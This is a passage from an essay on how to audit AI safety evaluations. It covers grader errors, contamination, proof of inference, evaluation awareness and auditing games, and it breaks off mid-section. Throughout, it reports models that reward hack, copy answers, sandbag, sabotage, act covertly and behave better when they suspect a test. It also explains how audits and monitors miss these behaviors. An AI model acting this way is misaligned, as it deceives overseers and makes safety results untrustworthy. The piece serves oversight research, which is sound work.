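Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often published AI safety evaluations reproduce. The evidence about why scores are wrong is better, though it comes mostly from tests of coding and other abilities. Many of the faults recur on every run, so an auditor who reproduces the developer's score can't assume it is right.

Graders are one common source of error. In the example above, suppose the model's true failure rate is 5% and the developer's grader detects only 60% of the failures. The developer will report 3%, and so will an auditor who uses the same grader. An auditor with a grader that detects all of them will report 5%, a difference caused by the graders rather than by chance or dishonesty.

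Graders can also reject good answers. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader marked it as a failure. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. In an evaluation of dangerous abilities, a grader that rejects correct answers makes the model look safer than it is.

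Safety evaluations are even harder to grade. In its November 2026 guidance, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, so the grader has to decide whether the model did the right thing with a request. Although a program can check whether code runs, it can't easily judge whether an answer about a drug dose was responsible, and developers commonly use another AI model as the grader. For research grants on evaluations, Anthropic recommends comparing such graders with human experts and publishing how often they agree, scoring with a different model from the one being tested, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. An auditor can do all of this with the developer's transcripts before running any new trials.

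Contamination means that the model has seen the questions or answers, either in training or by finding them during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected a statement that the model had trained on only the public training puzzles from a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1. It had also trained on the public test puzzles. Anthropic replaced the original chart, which showed scores on those test puzzles, with scores from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. An auditor who re-ran the public test would probably have confirmed the original scores, because the model would have had the same unfair advantage, and could have found the problem only by checking the training records.

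Agents with internet access can look answers up. Cursor, which sells coding software, used an AI agent to read transcripts from SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes, the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' past changes and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus apparently retrieved answers to about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points without them, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks anyway. An auditor who wants to know how much copying raised a score therefore has to block access to the answers and run the test again, because counting the cases of copying isn't enough.

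Correcting a flaw in an evaluation sometimes changes the score very little. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check found 11 questions in a web-research test that the model had answered in unintended ways. With the leaks removed, the model still got eight of the 11 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Copying answers is one form of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking. Re-running the evaluation with the original scoring would not have revealed the problem, because finding it required someone to read what the model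 did.

These faults bias scores in different directions. Reward hacking and contamination make a model look more capable, and can therefore make it look more dangerous than it is. In a safety evaluation that rewards good behavior, the same faults make the model look safer. Broken tasks and refusals hide ability. A developer under pressure to release a model has more reason to search for the faults that make it look dangerous, so an auditor should put the most effort into finding those that make it look safe.

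### Proving that a test took place

The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor may want to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. There are two main technical proposals for running a specific test on a specific model without revealing the questions or the weights.

Trusted hardware is the more practical of the two today. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a secure enclave, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer loads its encrypted weights, the auditor loads the encrypted test, and both approve the program that will run. The chip then releases only the score and a signed statement containing hashes of the program, the weights and the test. The auditor checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash of the weights matches that of the deployed model.

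Using an enclave usually slows the model only modestly, but it shifts trust to the chip's maker. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves when they had physical access to the machine, and in an audit the developer often owns the machine. Charnock and colleagues also object that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They think such privacy tools need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

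Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer first publishes a "commitment" to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that it can't change later. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presented a version of a DeepSeek model that could produce such proofs at a constant size.

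Until recently, proving inference was impractically slow for large models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion weights. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and outside researchers released in November 2026, is far faster. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it handles about 110 tokens a second on a single high-end chip, for a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them at a time. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify.

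At those speeds, proving 1,000 short trials would take one chip about two and a half hours, which would fit easily within an audit. Long agent tasks would take much more time. The UK AI Security Institute has given models up to 100 million tokens for a cyberattack exercise, and proving that many would take one chip more than ten days, even if each token took no longer to prove than in a short trial. Proving every answer to every customer is not feasible for now, because FlashProve needs about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load its makers tested.

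Random checks could reduce the number of proofs needed. Suppose a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, and an auditor picked 100 answers at random and demanded proofs for them. The chance of missing every substitution would be about 0.6%. This works only if the developer must commit to all its answers before it knows which ones the auditor will choose, and if the provable version of the model gives exactly the same answers as the one that served customers.

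A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the auditor, but it doesn't normally hide the questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model. An auditor who wants to keep the questions secret needs an enclave or a slower form of cryptography. The software can also have flaws. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a formally checked protocol and running code, and that its makers don't promise that the three match.

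Even a flawless proof of the computation shows only that a certain model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. Unless the auditor controls the random numbers that the model uses to pick tokens, the developer could generate twenty answers and prove only the most favorable one. If the grader is another AI model, its computation must be proved too. No proof about the model covers a website that an agent visited. These proofs also don't show whether the developer ran other tests and did not report them.

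### What a repeatable result leaves open

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what they measured and what claims the results support. Suppose a model refuses 97% of harmful requests written in plain English. A re-run can confirm that figure, but it is weak evidence of how the model responds to attackers who split a request into ten innocent-looking parts.

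Developers also report scores on tests of alignment, or whether a model has the aims its developer intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game these tests. An aligned model and one that has only learned what the test rewards could get the same score on every re-run. Auditors also lack a settled standard for rejecting a bad test because, according to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), the field has no agreed definition of a good evaluation.

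In tests of dangerous abilities, success is more conclusive than failure. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Their example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. An auditor who repeated that test exactly would have confirmed the 5%, but with a new harness the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

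That model is old, but the problem remains. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in its cyberattack exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A low success rate may not be reassuring either. If each attempt costs $10 and one in fifty works, an attacker who can keep trying pays about $500 per success.

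Re-running a developer's safeguard tests has the same weakness, because it measures only how well the safeguards stop the developer's own attacks. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way past the safeguards and built a custom harness that applied it across all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

The upper bound from the rule of three limits how often a model fails under the conditions of the test, so it doesn't apply to a different harness. Testers with a clear advantage over likely attackers can make a stronger case, but Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best method. The auditor can at least report how the score changed as the budget grew and whether it had leveled off. If it was still rising, OpenAI recommends describing the result as performance under that harness and budget, and as only a lower bound.

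## Checking that tested behavior matches behavior in use

Safety test results apply to a model in use only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Many models can now recognize tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and some behave differently as a result. An auditor who re-runs the developer's evaluation won't detect this, because the model can recognize the second run as easily as the first.

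### The Volkswagen diesels

The clearest precedent comes from car emissions testing. US regulators approved new cars based on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels carried software that detected this test. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company in September 2015, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running. The car ran its emission controls fully when these matched a test and weakened them on the road.

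Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and published the results in 2014. The US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the California regulator's laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit, which suggested that the instruments worked and that a diesel could comply on the road.

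These measurements didn't explain the gap. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but regulators still found high emissions afterward. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its models for the next year. In its notice, which covered about 480,000 US cars, the agency said emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

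Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, so investigators could look for the switch in the code. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use as a by-product of its training, in which case there would be no such line of code to find.

### Hospitals under inspection

People also perform differently during inspections, even when they aren't trying to cheat. The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, makes unannounced visits to them. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during these visits with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. It covered 1,984 hospitals and about 1.7 million admissions from 2008 to 2012. Because hospitals didn't know the dates in advance,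 the two groups of patients should have been similar.

During the visits, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, against 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%, with an adjusted gap of 0.38 points. The confidence interval for the overall gap ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. The study also couldn't establish what staff did differently.

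Surprise visits stop a hospital from preparing, but staff still know when the inspectors have arrived. AI auditors who keep their test questions secret have the same problem if the model can distinguish a test from real use. The hospital study also needed a huge sample to detect a small change, so an auditor who compares a few dozen test sessions with a few dozen real ones could easily miss a difference that matters.

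### How often models notice

The simplest evidence of evaluation awareness is a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

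A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. In an earlier study at the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models often mentioned the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. When the models could reason first, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The jump to 96% may partly reflect different scenarios and ways of counting.

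*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counts of written suspicion are only a lower bound on test awareness, because a model can be aware of a test without writing it down. The bound is probably getting looser. Citing the institute's December findings, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching. Among the limitations of its own assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

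### Whether they act differently

A model may notice every test and still behave as it does in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation invariance" and notes that Anthropic asks for it in its constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. To measure it, an evaluator has to change what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same.

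The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether telling a model that its task is part of a benchmark changes how often it cheats. Claude Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting shortcut, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. On an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still cheated. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The main comparison used only one task because such measurements are expensive.

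Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a more direct experiment on an older model, OpenAI's o3, by editing its written reasoning. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), removing remarks about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reasoning that it was being tested seems to have caused some of the model's good behavior.

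The effect can also go the other way. Abdelnabi and Salem warn in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Evaluation awareness can also change capability scores. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described cases in which the model recognized a web-research test and decrypted the test's answers. An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming every model is somewhat worse in use than in testing.

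How much awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behavior is mostly unknown. Anthropic reported that readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. Even specialists with good access can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute differed over whether newer models had behaved better in tests because of better training or because they suspected a test.

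This uncertainty can greatly weaken a clean result. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 trials but writes about being tested in 960 of them. Unless the auditor can show that this suspicion doesn't affect the model's behavior, only the other 40 trials are good evidence about ordinary use. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate then rises from about 0.3% to about 7.5%. Even 7.5% may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test in some of those 40 trials without writing about it.

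Bad behavior in a test still counts against a model that says the test was a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models can be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation when the models were connected to the real internet.

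### Models that recognize who is asking

An auditor's name alone may change a model's behavior. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published *User awareness in frontier models*. For the study, they made up 280 user accounts for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with a name, an email address and a short professional background. The accounts fell into four groups of 70: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary members of the public.

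The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude predicted its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. When the user was a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve the problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. The shifts were smaller but in the same direction when the user was an invented employee of an AI organization.

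These averages are small, but some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then compared her with control identities on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered this confidence for 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 after correcting for the number of models tested.

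Newer models seldom mention recognizing the user in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of traces. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, but their behavior still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

Much of the study measured what models said about themselves, and the researchers describe the effects as not obviously harmful so far, so it doesn't show that models behave well for safety researchers and badly for everyone else. A model that recognizes a person also hasn't necessarily recognized a test. But evaluators often use invented names and companies in their scenarios, which would hide any behavior that depends on a real, important user. Auditors should run some of their tests from accounts that don't identify them and compare the results with those from accounts that do.

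### Sampling real use

The closest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on ordinary roads is to examine what a model does for real users. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that test environments can't be trusted on their own and that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling of this kind "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

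Chiodo's method is good for checking whether a test predicted ordinary behavior. If a model cheats in 1% of test tasks and 4% of similar tasks for customers, the test predicted poorly. Steinhardt's objection applies most strongly to rare dangers. A Volkswagen polluted too much on ordinary drives, so a few trips were enough to reveal the problem. But a model may rarely get a chance to sabotage safety research, and a random sample of customers' sessions would probably contain no such chance. An auditor can use samples to find out how far to trust the tests, but still needs tests for situations that haven't arisen yet.

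Some sampling is possible before release. Anthropic's alignment assessments include evidence from pilot use reports and automated monitoring. Anthropic has also tested for destructive actions by resampling coding sessions, which means having the new model continue from some point in the record of an earlier session. The opening is realistic because it really happened. But the new model may notice that it didn't write the earlier steps, and once it takes over, testers have to simulate the computer's responses.

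### More realistic tests

Evaluators can also make tests harder for models to recognize. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the users and computer systems that the tested model interacts with. Unmodified, Petri often produced obviously fake responses and suspiciously convenient tools, so the team studied how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers and built an imitation of it with the same tools and instructions.

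They then had an AI summarize the tasks from records of their own institute's real Claude Code sessions, and ran those tasks through the imitation. They showed models a real session next to a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulated surroundings were convincing, at least to models of that generation.

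However, the scenarios that tested for sabotage of safety research were still recognizable as tests. The models' reasoning often referred to the high stakes and sensitive subject. Imitating the software better doesn't help, because the task itself makes the test recognizable. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the model would meet the same tasks in real use, since it would be equally likely to suspect a test there. That seems right for a task such as reviewing training data inside an AI company, but not for an opportunity for sabotage that no real user would create.

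The team found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models it tested, but acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught. The AI running the test could also go back and try another approach when the model voiced suspicion. In the final version of the conversation, the model may therefore have been less suspicious, or it may only have left its suspicion unstated. The researchers expect the effect of unstated suspicion to be minor for now, but an auditor should ask to see the discarded versions.

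Testing models with questions written by people also helps. In a separate study of how people ask whether they are talking to an AI, UK AISI found that human wording varied far more than machine-generated wording. Evaluators who use only machine-written questions will underestimate this variety and probably get a misleading picture of how the model behaves in use.

### Looking at internal activity

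A model's internal activity might show signs of test awareness even when its written reasoning doesn't. Researchers record the numbers inside the network, called activations, while the model processes prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, and look for a pattern that separates the two. They can then check for that pattern in new conversations, or strengthen or suppress it and see whether the model's behavior changes. Abdelnabi and Salem used this approach in what they describe as the first quantitative study of how test awareness affects behavior.

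A newer tool translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that these translations showed suspicion of being tested that the model had not written down in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. The low rate in normal use matters because we could learn nothing about tests from a tool that found suspicion everywhere. When Anthropic suppressed patterns related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehavior became more common.

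Outside evaluators usually can't do any of this, because they see only the model's answers and perhaps its reasoning. Souly and colleagues recorded no mentions of testing by GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that the model was unaware of being tested. Apollo Research argues that evaluators without deeper access should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects results. It wants evaluators to have at least the model's full written reasoning, its activations, the ability to train it further, and versions with weaker safety training. Where a developer can suppress evaluation awareness for its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

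The case for access is strong, because only a direct experiment on beliefs can separate a well-behaved model from one that behaves well when it suspects a test. Apollo Research conducts such evaluations and would benefit from the access, but its argument doesn't depend on that. It is less clear how much the readings can establish. For Mythos Preview, Apollo cites a 6.5% rate of unwritten awareness of being tested, while Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* gives about 29% of transcripts in behavioral testing. The figures may come from different methods and tests, and there is no independent record of what the model suspected to show which is more accurate.

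Suppressing the test-related pattern changes the model, so extra misbehavior might come from general damage rather than from the model no longer suspecting a test. An auditor can partly check this by making random changes of equal strength to the activations. If misbehavior rises only when the test-related pattern is suppressed, lost suspicion becomes a much more likely explanation. The developer also has to protect its secrets, so Apollo suggests doing the work in isolated environments, though it leaves the technical details to future research.

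### Examining training

The remaining option is to look at how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research proposes doing this through training-run assessments, in which outsiders examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's decisions in case they reveal something that isn't visible in the finished model.

Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being evaluated changes considerably during training. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked successive checkpoints whether they were in an evaluation. The starting model said yes almost every time. The rate fell sharply after the first stages of training, then rose again after reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful attempts. The model generally didn't mention being evaluated in its reasoning. An auditor who tested only the last checkpoint would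 have missed the earlier drop.

In the version that is easiest to arrange, the auditor sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. But the developer then controls the evidence. An auditor that can query the checkpoints directly can follow up on anything odd. Checkpoint tests also can't show whether the developer rewarded bad behavior in training, so Apollo Research wants inspections of the training data too. These could begin with an old training run or with two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently. In that second case, the developer would have to share only the data used between the two checkpoints.

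The work can run alongside training, so unlike tests of the finished model, it needn't delay a release. Secrecy is the larger obstacle. A developer can prevent outsiders from copying training data in bulk by keeping it on its own machines. But an evaluator can remember a valuable idea that fits in two sentences, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it, as companies do with their financial auditors.

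The method is also unproven, because evaluators have no real case of scheming to test it on. Scheming might develop without leaving recognizable signs at any checkpoint, and then examining the training run would miss it too.

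## Held-out tests and planted flaws

Auditors don't have a confirmed scheming model to practice on, but they can use cases where somebody already knows the right answer. In a held-out test, an auditor checks the developer's model with questions or attacks that the developer has never seen, so a good result can't come from preparing for them. Somebody can also test the auditors by putting a flaw into a model on purpose and seeing whether they find it.

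### Who holds the test

Keeping the questions secret from the developer protects a test against contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model that solved one problem from a public coding test and then wrote out the next ones in order. According to *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018), a developer could fit its model to any finite test it can see. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

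Research groups can also keep held-out tests, but someone has to pay for them. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. According to an Epoch statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a verbal agreement bars OpenAI from using them in training.

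Outsiders can't easily check a verbal agreement, but they can compare scores. If OpenAI's model does much better on the problems OpenAI has seen than on the holdout set, and other companies' models don't, then the access probably helped. The comparison needs a fairly large holdout set. With 50 problems, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only a big gap would be distinguishable from chance.

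Fewer people can also spot mistakes in a test when it is secret. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Only 12 of the problems are public, and outsiders might have found some of the errors sooner if they had been able to read the rest. Whoever holds a secret test should probably pay experts to work through it before anyone relies on the scores.

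### Leaks and retirement

Tests most often leak when auditors run them. Unless the auditor uses a secure enclave or has a copy of the weights, every question goes to the developer's servers, and the developer can keep it. A promise to delete the logs helps, but the auditor has to trust the developer to keep that promise. Contractors who wrote the questions may also reuse them elsewhere.

Scores reveal information about a test even when its questions stay secret. A developer that submits many checkpoints and picks the highest-scoring one benefits from luck, just like one that publishes only its best run. The auditor should therefore limit the number of submissions and report how many there were.

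College admission tests in the US deal with leaks by having everyone take the same version on the same day and then retiring it. In 2017, seven versions were enough for 1.8 million students. An AI auditor could do something similar by testing several companies' models in the same week.

A leaked test is easier to replace if a program can generate its questions. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, generates its questions from a secret key, and a new key produces a new set. But anyone can run the practice version, so a developer could still train on the same types of question. The method also works only where a program can calculate the right answer, which rules out many safety tests.

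An auditor should retire questions once the developer has seen them or a model can recite them. A less obvious sign of a leak is a higher score on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. If a model gets 85% on the old set and 70% on the new one, the old set has probably leaked.

On dangerous subjects, the answers may need more protection than the questions. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing each question with only a hash of its correct answer. A developer can hash its model's answer and check whether the hashes match, but a mismatch doesn't reveal the correct answer. Each answer must have one exact form, and short answers are vulnerable because someone could hash every plausible answer until one matched.

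### Committing to a test in advance

An auditor with a secret test could change it after seeing the results, for instance by dropping the ten questions on which the model did worst. Publishing a hash beforehand makes this detectable:

1. Before receiving the model, the auditor puts the questions, correct answers, grading rules and pass mark into one file, and adds a long random string.
2. The auditor computes the file's hash and sends it to the developer and to a third party that records the date.
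3. After the test, the auditor shows the file to a reviewer, who computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

This is a commitment, like the one a developer makes to its weights for a zero-knowledge proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) requires a commitment to be "hiding", so that nobody can learn the contents from it, and "binding", so that its maker can't later pass off different contents as the original. The random string makes the commitment hiding, because without it a developer could guess the questions and check the guess against the hash.

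The hashed file needs to include the grading rules because changing the grader can alter a score as much as changing the questions. MedPhysBench publishes a hash of the parameters of its 1,200 test questions, and hashes of the software that words the questions and grades the answers. An auditor who wants to reuse a test can hash each question separately, let the reviewer pick ten to inspect, and keep the rest secret.

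A matching hash proves that the file didn't change, but the auditor may have run a different one. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a dishonest test owner who shows the reviewer a good test and uses a poor one on the model. It proposes that the owner prove that the committed test was the one that ran, which an enclave makes fairly simple. An auditor could also commit to five versions and reveal only the most convenient one, so the third party should record every commitment the auditor makes.

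### Attacks the developer hasn't seen

Auditors can hold back attacks as well as questions. Suppose a red team finds 40 prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It gives the developer 20 of them, chosen at random, and keeps the other 20. After the developer announces a fix, the red team tries all 40 again. If the new safeguards stop 19 of the disclosed attacks but only 8 of the withheld ones, the developer has mostly patched the particular prompts it was given. The 40% block rate on the withheld attacks is the better guide to how the safeguards would handle similar attacks in future.

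Even 40% may be too high, because all the attacks came from one team and an outsider may think of different ones. Holding back a working attack also leaves the public exposed, so the red team should disclose the remaining 20 as soon as it has repeated the test.

The same reasoning applies to detection methods. If a developer trains a model until a lie detector stops flagging it, the lack of flags is no longer good evidence that the model is honest. An auditor therefore has reason to keep some methods out of the developer's training.

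### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. In an auditing game, one team makes such a model and another team investigates it without knowing what the flaw is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model invented documents about the biases of the AI graders that developers use in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the graders, even when that made its answers worse, and the researchers trained it not to reveal this.

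Four teams had three days to investigate. The three that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. This fits the argument of Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to look inside a model. But with only four teams, the pattern could be chance. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

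AI agents can play the same game repeatedly because each run starts with no memory of the last, while people would already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. The agent often fixated on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to winning, which supports the result from the human teams.

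Anthropic developed and scored the agent on the same game, so 42% may be too high. A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with each model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but only after a person read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent wrote tests for a given behavior, and in 88% of runs its test could tell a model with the behavior from one without it.

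### Games with innocent models

Every auditor in the Marks game investigated a flawed model, so there was no penalty for always assuming a flaw. The UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), also included models without a flaw. It studied sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed. A hidden trigger restored the full ability of those two, so the red team could prove that they were able to do better.

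The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three innocent models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught Cedar and cleared one of the innocent models, but changed their minds about the other sandbagger, which they had caught before. They ended up right about two of the five models. Training a sandbagger on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance on that test. The same kind of training sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging.

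Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers put more effort, for now, into removing underperformance than into detecting it. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do may not need to find out why it did badly. Taylor and colleagues also caution that one group of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, can't provide a reliable error rate.

Anthropic's auditors did much better in a game with an easier target. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to hide it. Anthropic then ran a lighter version of its usual pre-release audit on these three and two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to reach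 a verdict. He classified all five correctly and thought it more than 97% likely that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company.

The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the agent averaged scores over thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A developer that gives its auditor only average scores could therefore hide serious misconduct without falsifying anything.

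### Results across many models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into four models by different methods. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

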